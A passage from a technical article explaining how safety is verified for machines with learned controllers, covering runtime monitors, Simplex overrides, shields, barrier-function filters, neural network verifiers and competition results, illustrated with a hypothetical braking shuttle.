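The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The formula means that if the shuttle starts with enough room to stop, the gap is positive after every run of the program.

The program can repeat forever, so the prover can't check the repetitions one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through each repetition, and implies the requirement. Here the invariant is that the shuttle has enough room to stop (gap > v²/12) and v ≥ 0. The invariant describes the recoverable set, and the proof has the same structure as the induction above.

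For the braking option, KeYmaera X can show that the invariant stays true without solving the equations of motion. While the shuttle brakes, the gap shrinks at a rate of v. The distance needed to stop, v²/12, changes at a rate of 2v × (−6)/12 = −v, so it shrinks just as fast, and a gap that starts larger than the stopping distance stays larger. For the planner's option, the prover reduces the question to a statement about real numbers, that a gap above D(v) leaves enough room after up to 0.1 seconds at any permitted acceleration. Algorithms can decide any statement of this kind. But *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that the computation can grow so quickly with the statement's complexity that proving a true statement becomes impractical. A person may then have to supply an invariant or split the problem into easier parts.

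A computer-checked proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. KeYmaera X is a large program, but every step of a proof has to pass through a core of fewer than 2,000 lines, so a bug elsewhere can't make it accept a false proof, though it can make it fail to find one. Researchers have also confirmed that its logic is sound, using two other theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. The main thing the core doesn't check is arithmetic, which KeYmaera X passes to either Mathematica or Z3. For problems of moderate size, it can check the arithmetic itself instead of relying on them.

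### Comparing the model with the vehicle

The shuttle's proof in KeYmaera X is about a model whose brakes always work, but the real brakes may not work in all weather. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, turns the model into checks that run on the vehicle to detect when its behavior departs from the model. Each check compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and determines whether any run of the model could have produced the change.

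*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains how ModelPlex derives such a check. It starts from the formula ⟨program⟩(x⁺ = x), which means that some run of the program's loop body ends with every variable x at its newly measured value x⁺. ModelPlex then simplifies this, with a proof at each step, until only arithmetic on the old and new values remains. For the shuttle's controller, the result would be:

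a⁺ = −6, or (gap > D(v) and −6 ≤ a⁺ ≤ 2)

This is the same rule the Simplex monitor uses, but it is derived from the verified model instead of written by hand, which prevents errors in copying the formula. If the command violates the rule, the vehicle uses the backup.

ModelPlex can also derive checks that the physical system behaves as modelled. For example, the earlier model of a bouncing ball produces a check that a real ball fails, because a real ball rebounds more slowly than it lands. For the shuttle, the model should allow any deceleration of 6 m/s² or more, because otherwise the check would raise an alarm whenever the brakes worked better than specified. The check would then require the speed to fall by at least 0.6 m/s every 0.1 seconds during full braking.

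On the wet road, the speed falls by only 0.4 m/s, so the check fails 0.1 seconds after the brakes respond. By then, the shuttle needs 51.0 metres to stop but is 33.4 metres from the obstacle, so the alarm is correct but too late for braking to prevent the collision. Normal driving would have given no earlier warning, because the shuttle can slow gently at 2 m/s² on either road. Checks like this can reveal a false assumption only when the vehicle does something that depends on it, so engineers still need separate evidence about the road's grip.

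In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) tested how well real driving software matches a verified model. The software was the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers and accelerates the car along a planned path. A proof in KeYmaera X showed that a simplified car following a path to a target point stays close to the path and, if it reaches the target, has roughly the right speed there. A second proof showed that suitable acceleration and braking can always get it there. Ishii then wrote checks in the style of ModelPlex and applied them to logs from simulated drives around Shinjuku in Tokyo. The logs from each of two simulators gave about 2,000 to 2,800 short stretches of driving.

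With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, Autoware satisfied all the model's conditions and reached the target in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. It reached the target whenever it satisfied all the conditions, which is good evidence that the checks are useful. In the remaining stretches, the software did something outside the model, so the proof does not apply to them. Ishii ran the checks after the drives, so the checks could not trigger a backup.

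Some of these violations came from the acceleration limits. Autoware's settings restricted the controller's commands to 1 m/s² in either direction. Ishii's model allowed 1.5 m/s² to cover most of the exceptions in the logs, but some values reached 2.5 m/s². This would be serious for a Simplex design, because the actuator limit is the theorem's only assumption about the learned controller. It is safer to put a separate component between the planner and the motors that cuts off any command above the limit than to rely on the planner's settings.

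### Verifying the monitor's code

The proofs so far concern a formula, but the vehicle runs compiled code. A programmer might type 0.02 instead of 0.2, or the compiler might translate a correct program incorrectly. The proofs also use exact numbers, which computers round. A tool called VeriPhy turns ModelPlex monitors into machine code through a series of steps, each with its own proof. These steps also handle the change from exact to computer arithmetic.

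NASA uses a different tool, Copilot, to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Engineers describe the condition to monitor in a specialised language, and Copilot translates the description into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a program that proves each translation correct. It first shows that the description and the C program start in matching states. It then shows that whenever their states match before a step, both trigger the same alarms and their states still match afterwards, so by induction they behave identically at every step.

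Building the verifier took just under a year and revealed several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory. In another bug, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 instead of 0 for zero. A monitor with this bug could mistake a stationary vehicle for one moving forwards. Scott and colleagues have since used the verifier on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

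Scott and colleagues describe the limits of this guarantee. CopilotVerifier examines code that the compiler has not optimised, so engineers who optimise the final version have to trust the compiler not to change its behaviour. For calculations with decimals, the verifier normally shows that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, but not that the rounded result is close enough to the exact one. For the shuttle, 5 centimetres of spare distance probably covers the rounding error, but somebody has to check that it does. The proof also does not show that the engineers chose the right condition to monitor. If they wrongly enter 6 m/s² for a wet road, CopilotVerifier will confirm only that the C code uses that value.

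### Timing and authority over the brakes

The monitor also has to finish on time. T in the theorem is the longest possible time between checks, and a single missed check is enough for the shuttle to hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. Timing the monitor many times and taking the slowest result doesn't establish T, because the tests may not have included the slowest case. Ishii's model, for example, uses 0.03 seconds because that was the longest control step in the logs, but Autoware's settings allow steps of up to 0.06 seconds.

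Engineers can get a firmer bound on running time by analysing the longest path through the code and the slowest time the processor could take for each instruction. This is much easier for simple code. Copilot's C programs contain no loops or recursion, so there are relatively few paths to consider, and they use a fixed amount of memory. Even so, the evidence that the Langley monitors stay within their time and memory limits came from randomised tests and measurement tools, not from a proof.

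Limiting the running time of the monitor's own code isn't enough if other programs can delay it. On a shared processor, the planner might use so much computing time that the monitor starts late. One solution is a simple timer that applies the brakes unless the monitor's approval arrives within 0.1 seconds. Sheikhi and colleagues use a similar approach for monitors that need long calculations. If the calculation exceeds its time limit, the system follows a plan that the monitor approved earlier.

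Finally, the monitor must control which commands reach the actuators. Suppose the planner and the backup both send messages to the brakes, and the brakes follow whichever message arrived last. The backup orders full braking, but a few milliseconds later the planner's next message cancels it. The shuttle would then crash even if every earlier proof were correct. Desai and colleagues prevent this by having the monitor disable the planner's output whenever it enables the backup's. They also introduced bugs into the drone's main controller to test the override, and report that the drone remained safe.

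Disabling the planner's output works only if the planner can't interfere in some other way, such as by overwriting the monitor's memory or crashing the operating system they share. Sha calls this requirement protection, and lists it with timeliness and fault tolerance as the properties engineers must verify in such a design. He suggests building the trusted part directly into a configurable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it. Sheikhi and colleagues recommend running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware. In the shuttle, the planner could run on its own computer, connected to the brakes and motors only through the monitor.

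## Choosing how the override intervenes

The shuttle's monitor intervenes in the simplest way, by taking control from the planner and braking. This works because engineers can prove in advance that braking is safe. Many machines have no backup that simple, and a shuttle that made every correction with an emergency stop would be unpleasant to ride in. Engineers have therefore developed other designs, but they all still need accurate measurements of the system's state.

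| Design | What the override does | What engineers must prove | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backup | Switches to a backup controller | The backup keeps the system in the recoverable set | The known recoverable set is too small, causing needless interventions |
| Stored plan | Follows the last plan that passed a check | The check accepts only plans that stay safe forever | No such plan exists, or the check is based on a wrong model |
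| Shield | Blocks unsafe actions | A finite model includes everything the real system can do | The real system does something the model omits |
| Control barrier function | Changes the proposed action as little as possible | Some available action always meets the safety condition | The actuators are too weak to meet it |
| Reachability filter | Takes over at the edge of the largest possible recoverable set | The computed set contains no unrecoverable states | The system has too many variables for an exact calculation |
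| Predictive filter | Plans ahead from the current state | Every plan ends in a permanently safe state | The computer finds no plan in time |

### Storing a checked plan

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which engineers don't have to prove the backup safe, because the monitor checks the backup's plans while the system runs. The learned controller proposes a command, and the backup adds further commands to form a plan that ends somewhere permanently safe. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the monitor carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier. A safe plan is always available as long as the system starts with one and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one.

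Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the obstacle, and the planner proposes holding that speed. Doing so for 0.1 seconds and then braking takes 39.3 metres, so the plan passes the new check. The fixed threshold of 41.5 metres would have triggered braking, because it allows for full acceleration. The new check assumes that the shuttle does what the planner proposed. If a fault makes the shuttle accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, it hits the obstacle at 4.2 m/s.

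Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose backup was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft and only the networks, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. When a monitor checked the plans and required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet.

A margin of half a foot is enough only because the simulated aircraft move exactly as the monitor predicts. To allow for wind or sensor noise, the monitor must compute reachable sets instead of single paths. Computing these sets took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple, linear motion, but Mehmood and colleagues consider it intractable for large nonlinear systems.

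### Returning control to the network

A switching monitor also needs a rule for ending the intervention. If it returns control as soon as the planner's next action is safe, the planner and the backup controller may alternate rapidly. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two water tanks, where the main controller kept adding water and the backup kept closing the valve.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by making the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for taking it away. At the simulated rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees the network a few steps before the next intervention.

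Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network continues to propose actions, a simulation predicts where each would have led, and training penalises those that would have left the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues tested the rover's network without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions, before and after about 71,000 such updates. The number of runs that would have needed an override fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller with other layouts.

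For some machines, even the best backup is weak. Phan and colleagues also tested an insulin pump, which can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Its backup can only stop delivery, so the monitor has to intervene before an overdose becomes unavoidable. Their recoverable set also covers only the risk of low blood sugar, although high blood sugar is dangerous too and stopping insulin makes it worse.

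### Reducing needless interventions

To avoid overriding safe actions, Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the known recoverable set while the system runs. When the main controller proposes an action that would leave the known set, the software computes what the backup could do from the resulting states. If the backup would always return to the known set without violating the specification, the software adds those states to the set. If not, it searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back to the known set and adds this patch to the backup.

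Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car. Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes, each extension took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. Even half a second would be too slow for the shuttle, so it would have to brake first and use the larger set on later trips. Searching for patches was much slower, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours on one track and 18 on another. They therefore recommend doing the repairs in a simulator before deployment.

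### Shields

A shield is an override that engineers compute from a finite model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses an action, the environment chooses one of the action's possible results, and the controller loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region contains every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment chooses.

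A very coarse model of the shuttle could have four states:

- **Far:** the shuttle can drive for another step and still be able to stop.
- **Near:** it can stop if it brakes now.
- **Too late:** it hasn't hit the obstacle but can no longer stop in time.
- **Collision:** it has hit the obstacle.

| State | Possible results of driving | Possible results of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Far, Near | Far |
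| Near | Near, Too late | Near |
| Too late | Too late, Collision | Too late, Collision |
| Collision | Collision | Collision |

An algorithm finds the winning region by starting with the states that are safe now (Far, Near and Too late). It removes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. It removes Too late because both actions could lead to Collision. Far and Near remain because braking in either one keeps the shuttle in Far or Near. The shield therefore allows both actions in Far but blocks driving in Near.

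The shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the network's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation in the model.

The main example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

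The guarantee holds only if the finite model includes everything the real tank can do. If water flows in faster than the model allows, the algorithm counts the game as won by the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. The shield then offers no protection.

### Control barrier functions

A shield allows an action or blocks it, but a vehicle can also brake a little. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish switching from filters that make the smallest correction needed for safety. These filters often use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in the states that the filter must keep the system in. The filter enforces this condition, where α is a positive constant:

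dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The condition allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Since h never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), it can't become negative. For the shuttle, the filter chooses the acceleration a that solves:

minimise (a − planner's acceleration)², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0 and −6 ≤ a ≤ 2

Without the brakes' delay, a suitable function is h = gap − v²/12, the room left over after stopping. Its rate of change is −v − va/6, so the condition becomes a ≤ −6 + 6αh/v. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

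| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20.0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 43.3 m | 10.0 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

If the planner proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² when the gap is 53.3 metres, the filter holds the speed steady instead. A switching monitor with the same model and a check every 0.1 seconds would not intervene until the gap was 36 metres, and would then brake fully. The filter is gentler but starts to restrict the planner 24 metres earlier. Raising α to 4 delays this until 40 metres, but the braking is then more abrupt. A filter that runs only every 0.1 seconds also needs an extra margin to cover what happens between calculations.

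The optimisation may have no solution if the actuators are weaker than the engineers assumed. Suppose the brakes provide only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the filter still uses v²/12, and α is 1. If the shuttle starts 60 metres away at 20 m/s and the planner keeps commanding full acceleration, the filter works normally for about 1.5 seconds. The shuttle is then 30.3 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 17.2 m/s. The condition now requires more than 4 m/s² of braking, so the optimisation has no solution. Even with the brakes fully on, the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

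Using h = gap − v²/8 would prevent this, because full braking at 4 m/s² then satisfies the condition whenever h is at least zero. In general, engineers must prove that every state with h ≥ 0 has an available action that satisfies the condition. If there are several conditions, a single action must satisfy them all. For example, an obstacle ahead may require hard braking while a lorry close behind makes it unsafe. Software can relax one condition to get an answer, but that condition is then no longer guaranteed. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a failed optimisation can make such a filter unsafe, whereas Black-Box Simplex still has its stored plan.

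### Reachability and predictive filters

Finding a good h by hand is difficult for complicated systems. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one from the equations of motion. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as gap − 2 for the shuttle. The method computes:

V(τ, x) = the smallest g in the next τ seconds, under the best control and the worst disturbance

If V is positive, some way of controlling the system avoids failure for τ seconds, but if V is zero or negative, the worst disturbance can force a failure within that time. A filter can leave the network in control until V is almost zero and then use the best action, which it calculates from the slope of V. This overrides the network as little as possible, but the guarantee lasts only τ seconds, so τ must be long enough for the shuttle to stop.

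The standard way to compute V is to divide the state space into a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 points along each axis for a three-variable problem, or about 531,000 points in total. With six variables, the same spacing requires 282 billion points, or over 2 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Exact grid methods therefore become impractical at around six dimensions. A 13-variable model of a quadrotor drone would need more than 10²⁴ points. Exact methods can go further only if the system splits into parts that engineers can analyse separately.

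Researchers have moved past this limit by replacing the grid with a neural network that approximates V. Givens and colleagues tested their method on systems with up to 13 variables, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) went up to 40 in *Contract2Reach*. With these methods, however, it is no longer certain that every state the filter treats as safe really is. If the network overestimates V, the filter may treat an unrecoverable state as safe.

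Givens and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network to underestimate V slightly. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never labels an unsafe state as safe. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof doesn't cover it directly. Engineers could correct for the network's largest error by adding a safety margin, but they would need to bound that error in every state. Testing finitely many states gives only a probabilistic estimate.

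In simulation, their method had fewer collisions and mislabelled fewer unsafe states than two earlier methods. Lee and colleagues prove that their exact calculation converges to the right answer, but the network can still mislabel unsafe states. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) accept a probabilistic guarantee and refine the safe set near the system's current state while the system runs.

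A probability averaged over all states may not be enough for an override, because the filter's decisions matter most at the edge of the recoverable set. A planner that keeps proposing actions the filter overrides will spend much of its time there.

Predictive filters avoid computing V for every state. At each step, they look for a plan that starts from the current state with an action as close as possible to the network's proposal and ends in a set known to be permanently safe. They combine the stored plan of Black-Box Simplex with the small corrections of a barrier function. If the computer finds no new plan in time, it can continue with the previous one, as long as errors have stayed within the range allowed for in that plan.

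### Training the network under a filter

Engineers often switch the filter on during training so that the network doesn't damage a real machine while learning. But the network may come to rely on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 networks, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, training method and filter. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers then tested each trained network 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

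The table gives average success rates for one training algorithm, PPO, with a switching filter that simulates the backup to decide when to intervene:

| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

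Networks sometimes came to depend on the filter, and whether they did varied even between networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Penalising a network whenever it triggered the filter reduced the risk of dependence but did not remove it.

Success rates can also hide a network's dependence on the filter. In two-dimensional docking with a different switching filter, which used a safe set defined in advance, networks trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the safety limits on about 155 of 230 steps in an average run, while networks trained with the penalty broke them on about one step in 700.

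The worst approach was to train the network on the filter's corrected action as if it had been the network's own. PPO networks trained this way never succeeded in the same docking task, with or without the filter. In Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, networks trained on corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own unsafe proposals did so in none. A likely reason is that a network trained only on corrections never learns that its original proposals were bad.

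Other results are more favourable to training with a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not lower the best performance a network can eventually reach. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that predictive filters eliminated violations during training and improved final performance. Both results concern networks that keep their filter after training, so they don't conflict with those of Hamilton and colleagues, where dependence on the filter shows up when it is off.

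Dependence on the filter matters even if engineers never intend to switch it off. A shuttle planner trained this way might drive at full speed towards every obstacle and leave the braking to the monitor. Passengers would get repeated emergency stops on dry roads. The monitor brakes too late on wet roads, so the shuttle could have a collision that a cautious planner might have prevented by slowing down early.

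Engineers can check whether the planner depends on the monitor by testing the planner in simulation without it and by counting how often the monitor intervenes. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), one pendulum controller triggered its override on 80.6% of steps, so it relied on the backup most of the time.

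## Proving properties of the neural network and its control loop

Counting the monitor's interventions gives evidence about the planner only in the situations engineers try. A proof about the network can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody would think to test. These proofs matter most for machines without a simple backup, but they are also useful for a planner that should drive well without constant corrections.

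Tools can now prove many properties of a neural network in isolation. Proving that the network keeps a machine safe is much harder, because each output moves the machine and so changes the network's next input.

### Bounding a network's output

Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

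y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Trying values of x can't prove this, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method passes a range of values through the network, layer by layer. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound is sound but too loose to prove the claim. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two neurons as unrelated.

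Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so y is always at most 1.

A branch-and-bound tool computes a bound for a region of inputs. If the bound proves the property, the tool is done with that region. If the tool finds an input that violates the property, it reports the counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part.

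Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1, without any splitting.

For lower bounds, the tool can choose the slope, because ReLU(x) ≥ αx holds for any α between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. A slope of 1 for both gives y ≥ x − x = 0, which is exact. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, automatically searches for good slopes, which are the α in its name. The β stands for extra variables that let the bounds account for earlier splits (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

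Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same range, but the best upper bound from straight lines is 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 and bounding each part separately lowers the bound to 0.5.

A tool can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. Splitting input ranges works well when the network has only a few inputs, but an image has thousands. Splitting on neurons can also produce too many cases, since a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. In practice, the bounds often show that a neuron's input stays positive or stays negative throughout the region, so that neuron needs no split.

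### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier that extended the simplex method for linear constraints to ReLU networks. It split a neuron into its two cases, active and inactive, only when it had to. They also proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

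Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice. The system's designers wrote properties that it should satisfy. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), one of these is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

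The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools could each settle all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds per check. Each tool proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 the track grew to 24 benchmarks, with 13 tools taking part and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately basic entry, SuperSimple, ran a quick search for counterexamples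 and then computed linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, which gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds.

| Benchmark | Question | Parameters in the largest network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Does a sentence keep its class when someone rewords it? | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Do the outputs obey the engineers' properties? | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
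| Traffic signs | Does a sign keep its label when pixels change slightly? | 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 | Does an image keep its label when pixels change slightly? | 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| MetaRoom | Does an object keep its label when the camera moves slightly? | 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| VGGNet-16 | Does an image keep its label when pixels change slightly? | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

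A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The winning tool easily handled the largest network in the table, but no tool proved any of the traffic-sign instances.

About two thirds of the instances concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. These changes are often tiny. MetaRoom, for example, moves the camera by around a hundredth of a millimetre, which the shuttle covers in half a millionth of a second at 20 m/s. A proof for one camera image therefore doesn't cover the next image, or one with an obstacle in a different place.

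Even this modest property is hard to achieve. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be robust. On a standard set of small photographs, one of them labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN can prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct under those changes for 35.5%. Training for larger changes therefore also lowered ordinary accuracy.

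### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program, and it can have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and give 10 for a correct one. Eight of the 13 tools produced at least one incorrect result in the main track:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86) |
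| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic puzzles with known answers (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted handwritten digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated road images (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles with known answers (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Hidden counterexamples (1) |

These totals combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is not dangerous, since anyone can run the network on it and see that it is wrong, but a false proof could lead someone to put an unsafe network in a vehicle. Agate's total comes partly from a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

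The organisers have no comparable way to check a claimed proof. On most benchmarks, they can reject one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the table may leave out false proofs that no other tool exposed. For example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark with vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for only 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal faulty verifiers. The scores are therefore not enough to tell whether ACT has a better method for these networks or a bug.

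SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if none of those outputs violates it. This does not prove the property, and the tool's developer describes the results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox nevertheless received credit for 204 proofs obtained this way.

Some benchmarks are designed to catch false proofs. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, and the winner's only incorrect result and eight of NeuralSAT's occurred on it. Another benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

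Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances with no incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Their group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor. Vibecheck's score is good evidence that AI-written verifiers can be competitive. But a lack of incorrect results on these benchmarks doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, whether AI or people wrote it.

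A better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron network above, the proof would list the two halves of the range and the arithmetic for each. The checker would confirm that the halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic is correct. Who or what wrote the verifier then wouldn't matter, just as the small core of KeYmaera X makes bugs in the rest of the program harmless. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require such proofs.

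### Rounding errors

Many verifiers model a network with exact arithmetic, but the computer running it rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Changing the order to (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs can therefore run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs.

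Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another found an acceptable "counterexample" to it. In 2026, the counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to mark other tools' proofs as wrong.

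This makes the scoring fairer, but a property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic can still fail on the vehicle's computer because of rounding. Engineers can prove the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The file format can introduce errors too. Verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what each operation computes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, describes it in one sentence without mathematics. The verifier and the vehicle could therefore interpret the same file differently.

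### A correct network in an unsafe loop

A network can satisfy its own specification while the machine it controls violates the safety requirement. Suppose engineers require the shuttle's planner to order full braking whenever the shuttle is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap is 39 metres or less. This appears to leave a safety margin, because the shuttle needs only 37.3 metres to stop, including 33.3 metres after the brakes respond. A verifier could prove that the network always follows this rule.

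But the planner only updates every 0.1 seconds. If the gap is just over 39 metres at one update, it is 37 metres at the next and 33 metres when the brakes respond. The shuttle then hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. The network did what the engineers specified, but they overlooked the delay between updates.

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition covers this larger problem of networks in control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that balances a pendulum. Three tools proved that the network meets its requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse networks that update continuously, and it found that the same network fails the requirement when updated that way.

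Safety can also depend on how a person responds to the network. In another benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For most advice, the pilot can choose from several accelerations. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved that it stays clear of the other aircraft if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, the two aircraft come too close.

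### Computing reachable sets

To verify a control loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states, such as all gaps between 79 and 100 metres combined with a range of speeds. It bounds the network's outputs over that set, then computes the set of states the machine could be in at the next update. It repeats this for every update in the period being checked. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the requirement holds for the whole period.

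As in the analysis of a backup controller, each computed set is slightly too large, and the excess can build up from step to step.

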